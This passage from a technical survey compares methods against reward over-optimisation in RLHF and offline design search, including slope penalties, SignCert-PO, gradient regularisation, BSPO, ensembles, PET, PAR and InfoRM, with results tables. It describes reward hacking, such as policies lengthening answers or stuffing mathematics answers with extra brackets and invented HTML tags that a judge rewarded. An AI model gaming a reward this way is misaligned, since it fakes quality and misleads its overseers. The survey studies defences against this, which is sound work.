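Before the search begins, RoMA also trains the surrogate to withstand noise in its inputs and small changes to its weights. When Yu and colleagues removed parts of the method on a robot-control task, they found that this training greatly improved performance and that the slope adjustment improved it further. The slope penalty by itself therefore achieves less than the average scores suggest.

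A later retest was less favourable to RoMA. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of RoMA and ten other optimisers on four Design-Bench tasks. On the task of designing a four-legged robot called Ant, RoMA scored 0.569 against 0.303 for plain gradient ascent, but COMs, a method RoMA had beaten on this task in the original tests, scored 0.897. On two tasks that involve finding DNA sequences to which a given protein binds, RoMA did worse than plain gradient ascent, scoring 0.665 against 0.980 and 0.550 against 0.651.

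DNA, like text, has no slope between letters. For discrete inputs, RoMA therefore trains a second network to convert each sequence into continuous coordinates, then searches those coordinates. Poor coordinates could explain the low DNA scores, although RoMA beat gradient ascent on both discrete tasks in its original tests.

Too strict a slope limit also prevents a model from fitting its training data. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) makes this point about a model that evaluates bidding strategies for online advertising, and combines a Lipschitz limit on that model with a KL limit on how far new strategies may move. A reward model's slope limit must likewise be loose enough for the model to fit its preference data.

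### Flattened rewards for image generators

An image is a list of pixel values, so a reward for images also has a slope in the output. Many methods for fine-tuning image generators follow this slope directly, changing the generator's weights in whatever way makes its images score higher. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, leave the reward model alone but replace an image's reward with the lowest reward within a small distance ρ of it:

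$$\min_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} r(x+\epsilon) \;\approx\; r(x) - \rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\|.$$

To a first approximation, this subtracts a penalty proportional to the slope. An isolated spike in the reward then loses much of its value, because the images around it score poorly. But if the score rises by 0.4 points per hundred tokens at every length, every answer gets the same penalty, and a policy still gains 0.4 points for each extra hundred tokens. Flattening can therefore protect against narrow errors, but not against a score that keeps rising with some feature after people stop valuing more of it.

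Kim and Sim also flatten the reward with respect to the generator's weights, by using the lowest reward that a small change to those weights could produce. Their full method, RSA-FT, combines both kinds of flattening.

One experiment checked whether steepness accompanies poor quality by fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tracking how steep the reward was around its images. Steepness had a correlation of −0.80 with quality scores from PickScore and −0.67 with those from ImageReward, two other reward models. The measurements follow training over time, and any two quantities that drift during training will be correlated, so this is weak evidence that steepness caused the decline in quality.

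The fine-tuning experiments are more direct. AlignProp, an existing method, lowered PickScore on one set of prompts from 20.55 to 20.21 while raising the score it was training on. With RSA-FT added, PickScore rose to 21.53, ImageReward rose from 0.03 to 0.53, and HPSv2.1, a version of the training reward, rose from 24.9 to 32.0. Because RSA-FT also improved the training score, some of the benefit probably came from more effective optimisation rather than from avoiding errors in the reward.

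The gains for stronger methods were smaller. With ReFL, for example, PickScore rose from 21.96 to 22.13 on the same prompts. For DRTune, another stronger method, the results table shows ImageReward rising to 1.452, but the text gives 0.903. Nearly all the evidence comes from using reward models to score results obtained with other reward models. Seventeen people also compared images, but Kim and Sim consider that too few for definite conclusions.

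### Sensitivity to the reward model's weights

Dao and colleagues propose a penalty of their own, IGNITE, that limits the slope in the surrogate's weights. Write ω for these weights and h(ω) for the average prediction over the recorded designs. IGNITE trains the surrogate to fit the records while keeping

$$\rho\,\|\nabla_\omega h(\omega)\|$$

below a threshold. This is roughly the largest change in the average prediction that a change of size ρ in the weights could cause. Suppose some small change to the weights would turn the surrogate into the true function. If no small change alters the predictions much, the surrogate must already be close to the truth.

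The argument assumes that a small change could turn the surrogate into the true function, which is doubtful where the surrogate is badly wrong. Using the average prediction is also a weakness, because a change that raises some predictions and lowers others can leave the average unchanged. The penalty also may not affect how steeply the output changes with the input. In the example r = w·x, the slope of the average score with respect to w is the average length of the recorded answers. This doesn't depend on w, so the penalty would not make the score change less steeply with length.

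Dao and colleagues added IGNITE to each of the 11 optimisers on each of the four tasks. The best design improved in 35 of the 44 cases, stayed the same in five and got worse in four. The average gain among the improved cases was 1.9 percentage points on the normalised scale, and the largest was 9.6. The average change across all 44 cases was a gain of about 1.5 points. Many individual gains were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but 35 improvements and only four losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Very strict thresholds made the results worse because the surrogate no longer fitted the records, and very loose ones also made them worse. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) describes a similar sensitivity penalty that developers can add to existing optimisers.

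For language models, Ono and colleagues ask how far the reward model's final-layer weights, w, could move before an answer's advantage changed sign. The advantage, A, is the answer's score minus its group's average score. It equals w·(h − h̄), where h is the last hidden layer's output for the answer and h̄ is the group's average of h. Training makes the answer more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative, so a change of sign would reverse the direction of training for that answer.

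Since a change of size ε in w shifts the advantage by at most ε‖h − h̄‖, the sign of the advantage survives any change smaller than

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\|h-\bar h\|}.$$

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of change to guard against. Consider two answers that each beat their group's average by 1 point, one 5 units from the average and the other 20. Their radii Δ are 1/5 = 0.2 and 1/20 = 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first answer's advantage falls to 0.5 and the second's becomes −1, so training makes the second answer less probable.

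Reversals like this are common by design, because SignCert-PO sets ε in each batch so that a chosen share of the answers have a radius smaller than ε. In one set of runs that share was 40%, so training moved 40% of the answers opposite to the direction the reward model indicated.

Because A equals w·(h − h̄), dividing A by the distance gives the slope of the score along the line from the group's average to the answer. A small radius therefore means a shallow slope in the last hidden layer. SignCert-PO gives more weight to steep directions and less to shallow ones, the opposite of what a penalty on the slope in the output does. The radius also doesn't depend on distance, so an answer ten times as far from the average in the same direction has ten times the advantage but the same radius.

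Ono and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. A gold reward model supplied the preference data and evaluated the results. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The baseline, Dr.GRPO, is a form of group relative policy optimisation that does not divide by the standard deviation of the scores. UWO uses several reward models and lowers the reward where they disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) introduced BSPO, which discourages text unlike the reward model's training data. AdvPO lowers the reward where the preference data leave the final weights uncertain. The table shows how often the gold model rated the policy's answer above a reference answer.

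| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| UWO | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
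| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings. Its most convincing results are for summaries with Pythia 1B and instructions with Qwen 1.5B. In the second of these, ordinary training left the policy worse than it started, while SignCert-PO improved it by nearly 11 points. On summaries with Qwen 1.5B, SignCert-PO scored 12 points below BSPO and did no better than the baseline. Its lead in the last column is within the variation between runs, and several of the other methods' figures come from a single run.

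Ono and colleagues tuned every method for the highest win rate with the gold model, which a developer without a gold model could not do. The method's advantage was largest when the reward model was trained on only 116,000 comparisons and narrowed with more data, as expected if the method compensates for a poorly determined w. The method added almost no training time.

The derivation allows only the final layer to change, so a further experiment changed every weight in the reward model. Answers with a larger Δ kept their sign more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The radius is therefore a reasonable guide to which verdicts depend on the exact weights, but it cannot detect an error that every similar reward model would share.

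### Flat maxima in the policy's weights

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model unchanged and penalise the slope of the expected reward in the policy's weights. Three of them also worked on SignCert-PO. With J(φ) for the average learned score of a policy with weights φ, training maximises

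$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To find out how the gradient changes, the algorithm computes it twice, at the current weights and a small step away, and uses the difference. Both calculations use the same answers, which keeps the cost low. In one setup the penalty lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

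The penalty is zero at the top of any smooth peak because the gradient is zero there, so every maximum of J remains a maximum of the new objective. The penalty therefore cannot remove a sharp, spurious peak, only make training less likely to climb it, because its sides are steep.

The argument for the penalty has three steps. First, penalising the gradient steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the weights reduce reward only slightly. Second, for a policy at a flat maximum, the learned score rarely differs sharply between two similar answers. Third, if true preference has a Lipschitz bound, a sharp difference in score between similar answers must be an error, so reducing the number of sharp differences reduces errors of this kind.

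The last step has a precise form. Let L be the Lipschitz bound on true preference. Call a pair of answers sharp if they are at most δ apart but their learned scores differ by more than K, with K greater than Lδ. If P is the probability that two answers from the policy form a sharp pair, then

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P,$$

where the excess is the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's answers minus the loss that true preference would have. For example, suppose true preference differs by at most 0.4 points between answers that close, and 10% of pairs have learned scores more than 2 points apart. The excess loss is then at least 2 × (0.881 − 0.599)² × 0.1 = 0.016. For comparison, a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69.

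The inequality shows that sharp pairs imply errors, but a reward model without sharp pairs can still be inaccurate. In the earlier example where people lose patience at 1,000 tokens, true preference falls by 0.5 points per hundred tokens while the learned score rises by 0.4. The learned score is less steep than true preference, so there are no sharp pairs and the lower limit on the excess loss is zero. Yet the reward model ranks every pair of long answers in the wrong order.

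Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and warn that their penalty could even cause reward hacking if the learned score has a maximum that is flat but wrong, though they did not observe this. Their proof also assumes that outputs are continuous and normally distributed around an average, and it requires a measure of distance between outputs, which is hard to define for text. A Lipschitz bound on true preference is also questionable in mathematics, where changing a single digit can make an answer wrong.

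Their first experiments test the idea indirectly, by periodically resetting the reference model in the KL penalty to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank. As it shrank, the reward model's loss on the policy's own answers also fell. On summaries, resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62% to 78%, but left the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's at about 82%. In theory, several resets lead to the same optimal policy as a weaker KL penalty, but weakening the penalty directly did not match the gains. This suggests that the path training takes affects the result.

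The penalty experiments used AlpacaFarm with Qwen models of three sizes. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged how often the final policy's answers beat reference answers.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
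| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty, used without a KL penalty, did best at every model size. Each method's strength was tuned separately and training was stopped early, so a badly chosen KL penalty alone does not explain the result. Repeating the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave reward models of differing accuracy. The gradient penalty had its clearest lead with the less accurate reward models, but resets did slightly better than it with the most accurate.

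A second set of experiments used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked whether the answer was correct and in the right format. In the other, a small language model was given the right answer and rated correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of test problems that the policy solved.

| Training | Program, 0.5 billion | Program, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
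|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy learned to get high scores from the judge but lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The gradient penalty prevented this and beat the KL penalty by 12 points. The policy still did worse than one trained with the program, at 67.8% against 75.7%, so the judge's errors continued to reduce performance.

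The gradient penalty could help by improving optimisation or by reducing exploitation of a flawed score, and the columns for the program help to separate these explanations. The program checks answers exactly, which leaves little room for errors about correctness, yet the penalty still added 3 to 4 points over no penalty. Some of its benefit therefore comes from better optimisation. For instance, without the penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy concentrated too much on the easier reward for correct formatting. With the judge, the penalty added 20 and 66 points, far more than with the program. This difference is good evidence that the penalty reduces exploitation of a flawed score, at least for small models and this judge.

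### Smoothing the score from token to token

A reward model produces a score after every token, but standard training uses only the last one, so the earlier scores are close to noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trains each score to predict the final one. The added penalty includes the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' scores and the squared difference between each score and the final one.

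With Llama 3.1 8B, the typical change in score from one token to the next fell from about 3 points to a quarter of a point. Halfway through the two answers in a pair, the better one had the higher score 85% of the time, up from 51%. Accuracy on complete answers hardly changed, at 92.5% against 92.6%. After smoothing, the score still changed sharply where the text justified it. For example, when an answer listing Fibonacci numbers contained a 10 instead of an 8, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number. A penalty 100 times the usual strength, used on its own, smoothed the scores too much and reduced accuracy on complete answers to 87%.

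Adding one token is a small edit, so this slope is related to the slope in the output. But the penalty compares a text only with its own beginnings, never with a different text of similar meaning. Small steps can also add up, so a score that rises by a quarter of a point per token could gain 250 points over 1,000 tokens. And because the policy receives only the score of the complete answer, it could exploit a jump that occurs only at the end. Nikulkov notes that the score often jumps at the end-of-text marker.

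Tests on unfamiliar data showed a small benefit. Nikulkov trained reward models on each of three preference datasets and tested them on the other two. Smoothing improved accuracy in four of the six combinations and reduced it in two, with an average gain of 0.7 percentage points across all six. The largest gain was from 71.7% to 75.4%, and the largest loss was from 58.1% to 56.5%.

After reinforcement learning with each type of reward model, a judge compared the resulting policies on 1,000 prompts. It preferred the policy trained with the smoothed reward model on 33.7% of the prompts and the other policy on 34.3%, with no clear winner on the rest. Smoothing did cut peak memory use by 27%, because the smoothed model could also do the work of a second network that PPO normally needs. The experiment did not continue optimisation until quality fell, so it provides no evidence on whether smoothing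 delays over-optimisation.

*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a related penalty to models that score an agent's progress from images. It penalises changes in reward that are out of proportion to the changes in state over a short run of consecutive states. It first divides the rewards by their average, so shrinking all the scores doesn't reduce the penalty, as it would with simpler slope penalties. The approach works best where being near the goal means being close to success, which is seldom true of edits to a text.

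### How far from the data these results reach

In the summary experiments with Pythia 1B, ordinary training reached its highest gold score at a KL divergence of about 100 and then declined. The learned score's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, which is the level of guessing. SignCert-PO reached a similar or better gold score at a fraction of that KL divergence, and accuracy stayed at around 60%. Much of its benefit therefore came from keeping the policy closer to its starting point, where the learned score was still often wrong. When Ono and colleagues reduced the KL penalty to a tenth of its usual strength, the gold score collapsed with SignCert-PO as well.

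In the mathematics experiments, policies trained without a penalty filled their answers with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. The gradient penalty kept the policy away from such answers without changing how the judge scored them. Best-of-n sampling or a deliberate search could still exploit the same scoring errors, because the penalty does not apply to methods that leave the policy's weights unchanged.

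Design searches probably go further, though no one reported the distances. RoMA's best Ant designs scored 468.5, more than four times the score of the best recorded design. Dao and colleagues also measured sensitivity to the surrogate's weights at designs the search had found. On one of the DNA tasks, IGNITE reduced this sensitivity from 1.07 to 0.63 for gradient ascent, so the penalty's effect extended beyond the recorded designs. But the surrogate didn't become noticeably more useful there, since the best design's score rose only from 0.651 to 0.653, well within the variation between runs.

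None of these experiments measured how steep the true function was outside the data, so they do not test the derivative-extrapolating assumption. None of the language-model experiments penalised the reward's slope with respect to the output while training the reward model itself. One could do this by training two reward models on the same comparisons, one with the penalty and one without, and running the earlier searches for high-scoring gibberish against both.

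## Experiments with limits that do not depend on slope

Many tested defences against over-optimisation do not limit a slope. Some keep the policy close to familiar answers or lower uncertain scores. Others cap the size of the score or restrict the information used to compute it. They differ most in what they guarantee about answers unlike any in the preference data.

### Probability ratios and distances

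Let μ be the distribution of the compared answers and |e| the size of the reward model's error. If a policy π makes no answer more than C times as probable as it is under μ, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \le C\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}|e|.$$

Slope limits give a different inequality, with W for the Wasserstein distance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \le \mathbb{E}_{\mu}|e| + (L_r+L_f)\,W(\pi,\mu).$$

Suppose the compared answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 tokens, the average error on them is 0.1, and L_r and L_f are 0.4 and 0.5 points per hundred tokens.

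| Lengths the policy writes | Limit on average error from the ratio | Limit from the slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1,000 tokens | 1.0 | 4.15 |
| 1,900 to 2,000 tokens | none | 13.15 |

Within the data, the ratio gives the tighter limit and requires neither a distance between texts nor a smooth preference. Outside the data, μ is zero and C is infinite, so the ratio gives no limit. The slopes still give a finite limit there, but they require both assumptions, and a limit of 13 points is too loose to be much use.

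If the compared answers come from a language model, every string has a nonzero probability, but C can still be very large. For a policy that prints a string of probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ one time in a hundred, C is about 10⁴¹. Methods based on probabilities therefore cannot limit the error away from the data, so they try to keep the policy near the data.

### Staying within the data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* applies this idea to each token, using a method called behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). BSPO estimates how probable each next token is in the preference data, given the text so far. In theory, a token is unsupported if that probability is zero. A network's estimate is never exactly zero, so the experiments counted tokens with an estimated probability below one in 10,000 as unsupported. The estimate comes from the reward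 model, which keeps its layer for predicting the next token alongside the layer that outputs a score.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that will follow from each partial answer. BSPO sets the critic's target after an unsupported token to a fixed value below any possible reward (−15 in the experiments) and leaves the other targets unchanged. The policy then learns to avoid unsupported tokens.

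With exact values, this procedure provably improves the policy until it has the highest learned score of any policy that uses only supported tokens. If the reward model overrates an answer made of supported tokens, the theorem still allows the policy to end up producing that answer.

The reward model ranks answers with unsupported tokens less accurately. The researchers collected answers from ordinary PPO training, paired each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt, and compared the reward model's ranking of each pair with a gold model's. Over three runs, the rankings matched on 72–76% of pairs with supported answers, but on only 58–62% of pairs with unsupported ones.

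In the main experiment, the researchers used a gold model with 8 billion parameters to label 30,000 pairs, then trained reward models of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on them. The policy was Alpaca-7B. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising for all three reward models, while most of the other methods over-optimised. BSPO policies also did not deteriorate at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty already had.

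In a further test, the reward model was trained on the original preference dataset, and GPT-4o judged the policies. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting model. The ensemble method used the lowest score from several reward models.

| Training | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

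Later results were less consistent, and BSPO led in only one of the six settings that Ono and colleagues tested.

The rule can allow an answer far from the data if every token in it is supported. If each of 400 tokens has a probability of one in a thousand, every token passes, yet the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰⁰. The rule can also be too strict. If one token in a thousand in ordinary answers falls below the threshold, a third of 400-token answers contain at least one such token. Thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ worked well, while 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ slowed improvement. According to the paper, an unfamiliar prompt may also have no supported answer.

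### Lowering uncertain scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same comparisons. Thomas Coste and colleagues proposed two ways of using one in 2023. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) takes

$$\text{average score} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the scores}.$$

Suppose true preference for an answer is 3 and four reward models score it 8, 3, 2 and 7. The average is 5, the lowest score is 2, and UWO with λ = 1 gives −1.5, so taking the lowest score or using UWO removes the overestimate. If the scores are instead 8.0, 8.2, 7.9 and 8.1, the lowest is 7.9 and UWO gives 8.04, so both still overestimate by about 5 points. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduce over-optimisation without eliminating it, and shared errors like these are the usual explanation.

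The four reward models in each of the BSPO paper's ensembles differed only in their random seeds. Such models should disagree along directions in which the data never vary, because their weights there keep different random starting values. They should disagree little about length if they all learned from the data to reward it. In the experiments, policies trained with UWO did lengthen their answers almost to the maximum allowed.

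AdvPO needs only one reward model. It estimates uncertainty from the last hidden layer, where the score is linear. For a linear score, the standard measure of uncertainty is proportional to

$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^{\top} M^{-1} z},$$

where z is the difference between an answer's hidden numbers and those of a reference answer. M adds up the products (h_a − h_b)(h_a − h_b)ᵀ over all compared pairs, plus a small constant that makes it invertible. If the squared differences along some direction add up to 10,000, moving 20 units that way gives an uncertainty of 20/100 = 0.2. If they add up to 1, the same movement gives 20.

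This distance is therefore large in exactly the directions that the comparisons leave undetermined. Like the confidence limits discussed earlier, it relies on true preference being linear in the hidden layer. AdvPO had mixed results in Ono and colleagues' tests.

Yu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity without assuming a linear preference. They train a small network on ordinary answers to reproduce the numbers in one of the reward model's hidden layers. It should do this badly for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. They tested the penalty, which they call caution, with best-of-n sampling from Llama 3.2 3B. The measure of quality was the share of correct answers, here with n = 512:

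| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty was trained only on GSM8K, but on the other two tests it worked best without a reward model. When the reward model is bad enough, picking the most typical answer works better than relying on its scores.

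Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the penalty promoted a correct answer in the required format and demoted a wrong answer that lacked it. The penalty also depends on the small network generalising poorly. A larger network reproduced the hidden numbers more accurately but led to lower final accuracy, apparently because it could also reproduce the hidden numbers of unusual answers.

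### A deliberately pessimistic reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model r and continues training it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] + c \cdot \text{loss}(r).$$

The first two terms are the average score of best-of-n answers, chosen by r, minus the average score of a reference model's answers. The last term is the Bradley-Terry loss on the human comparisons, weighted by c. Training lowers the scores of the answers that r rates highest, unless doing so makes r predict the human choices too badly. The lower extrapolation bound is similarly pessimistic, but a slope limit, rather than the loss on the comparisons, determines how low the score may go.

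Their theorem assumes that the reward model can represent the true preference function, and it bounds how far best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic model can fall short of any best-of-n policy that the data cover. Coverage is measured by how large a candidate reward model's error on a policy's answers can be relative to its error on the data. If the data contain no information about some kind of answer, this ratio can be infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee relative to a policy that produces such answers.

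Even with good coverage, the guarantee can be too loose to rule anything out. It contains the factor (1 + eᴿ)², where scores lie between −R and R. With R = 5, 100,000 comparisons, a coverage coefficient of 1 and a generous value of 1 for the reward model's complexity term, the permitted shortfall is about 86 points, but the whole range of scores is only 10 points. With R = 1, the same calculation gives 0.05 points.

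The experiments used Pythia 1B for both the policy and the reward model, on summaries of Reddit posts. Qwen2.5-32B judged how often the policy's summary was better than a person's. With best-of-64 sampling, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. PPO gave these results:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
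| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PET prevented the collapse, and the policy still performed well far from the reference model. But it scored only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary method with a KL penalty. The second task was to continue film reviews positively. The same model labelled the preferences and evaluated the results, so the measure was exact. PET scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for the best alternative.

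PET directly lowers scores only for answers that the base model produces within 64 attempts. Best-of-64 sampling moves at most 3.2 nats from the base model, while the PPO policy reached a divergence of 114. The pessimism therefore carried over to very different summaries in this experiment, but the theorem covers only best-of-n policies and does not explain why. A string that the base model almost never writes could keep an inflated score throughout PET's training.

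### Capping the size of the score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, keep the reward model but transform its output. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), gives the policy the reward

$$r_{\text{PAR}}(y) = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where y_ref is the reference model's answer to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer, according to the reward model, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The default version averages over ten reference answers, though one works about as well.

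The transformation also reduces the slope, to at most a quarter of its original value and much less at high scores. Suppose a 1,000-token answer gets the same learned score as the reference answer, and the score rises by 0.4 with every additional 100 tokens. The PAR reward is then 0.5 at 1,000 tokens, 0.98 at 2,000 and 0.9997 at 3,000, so the second thousand extra tokens add only about 0.02, compared with 0.48 for the first thousand.

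But longer answers still get higher rewards. Because σ always increases, PAR never changes the ranking of answers to a prompt, so best-of-n sampling picks the same answer as before. If gibberish scores 26 points above the reference answer and a good answer scores 2 points above it, the gibberish still gets the higher PAR reward, almost exactly 1 compared with 0.88.

A bounded reward combined with a KL penalty, however, limits the policy without any assumption about slopes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has strength β, the optimal policy makes no answer more than e^(1/β) times as probable as the reference model does. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005, which allows a factor of e²⁰⁰. Kwa and colleagues found an adversarial string with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, which would remain practically impossible under this limit, but a string with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ could become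 common. With β = 0.05, the factor would be e²⁰, and both strings would remain practically impossible.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO on the UltraFeedback preference data and evaluated each method after one pass through the prompts. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers. The win rates below are against the model before reinforcement learning and are corrected for length.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
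|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| Reward model with the averaged weights of five others (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.7 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 |

Clipping failed completely, possibly because its limits follow the running average and can rise along with the scores. So it matters how a method bounds the reward, as well as whether it does.

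The figures come from a fixed point in training, after several methods had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improves the peak win rate. Its main benefit is to keep the policy good for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops. On a second dataset, ordinary PPO with Gemma 2 9B ended with a win rate of zero while PAR remained stable, but with Qwen3-4B neither collapsed. The benefit was smaller with group relative policy optimisation, which has no critic. This suggests that PAR helps largely by making the critic easier to train, and not only by limiting errors in the score.

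Two of the authors also judged 200 pairs of answers. They preferred PAR's answers in 70.0% and 71.5% of pairs, close to GPT-5 nano's 68.5% on the same pairs.

Another approach discourages extreme scores while the reward model is being trained. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that keeps the sum of scores in each training batch near zero. With 8-billion-parameter reward models trained this way, policies wrote answers 40% shorter and their AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate rose by 7%. Like PAR, the penalty limits the size of scores but does not identify which answers deserve high ones.

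### Limiting what the reward model can use

InfoRM, the reward model in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead limits the information about an answer that can affect its score. It converts each answer into a short list of numbers, adds random noise and computes the score from the result. Training rewards correct predictions of people's choices and penalises any other information the list carries about the answer. This is meant to discard features irrelevant to preference, such as incidental style.

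InfoRM is based on the assumption that irrelevant features don't help predict the comparisons. If people in the data usually chose the longer answer, length is informative and passes through the bottleneck. The bottleneck then doesn't make InfoRM any more likely than an ordinary reward model to stop rewarding length at 2,000 tokens. Accuracy on RewardBench, which served as unfamiliar data, rose by a modest 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points across four base models, while accuracy on familiar data hardly changed.

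The 2025 version adds a penalty for distance. Let s be an answer's list of numbers, and let m and Σ be the mean and covariance of the lists for answers from the model before reinforcement learning. The policy receives

$$r(y)-\gamma\sqrt{(s-m)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-m)}.$$

The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions in which ordinary answers vary little. By this measure, answers that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking, for being repetitive, off-topic or excessively cautious, lay much further from the centre than others. Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate the two groups clearly, and neither did the hidden activations of a standard reward model.

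The method runs without a slope limit, but a guarantee would require a similar condition. The penalised score is a lower limit on true preference only if the reward model's error never exceeds γ times the distance, which the training does not ensure.

The researchers trained four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They had no gold score, so GPT-4 compared the answers. The table gives wins and losses on the harmlessness prompts against a standard reward model with a KL penalty; the rest were ties.

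| Base model | InfoRM alone | InfoRM with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% to 28.4% | 42.8% to 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6% to 32.9% | 45.2% to 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7% to 37.8% | 33.9% to 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1% to 27.3% | 42.1% to 18.8% |

The bottleneck alone did about as well as the KL penalty, though on helpfulness prompts InfoRM alone beat the standard model with a KL penalty by wide margins. The distance penalty made the larger difference. With it, InfoRM also beat ensembles on both kinds of prompt for all four models. On Llama 2 7B, for example, it won 45.5% of the helpfulness comparisons against the ensemble's lowest score and lost 16.7%.

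### A mistake that every reward model shares

Suppose every reward model trained on some dataset gives 7 points to a fluent but repetitive answer of 2,000 tokens, which people would rate at −2. An ensemble doesn't correct the score, because it responds only to disagreement and these models agree. Averaging the models' weights doesn't help either. PAR reduces the answer's advantage but still ranks it above good answers of ordinary length. InfoRM's bottleneck fails if the mistake comes from a feature that predicts preference in the data. PET can correct the score only if the base model sometimes writes such answers, or if the pessimism it learned from other answers carries over to this one.

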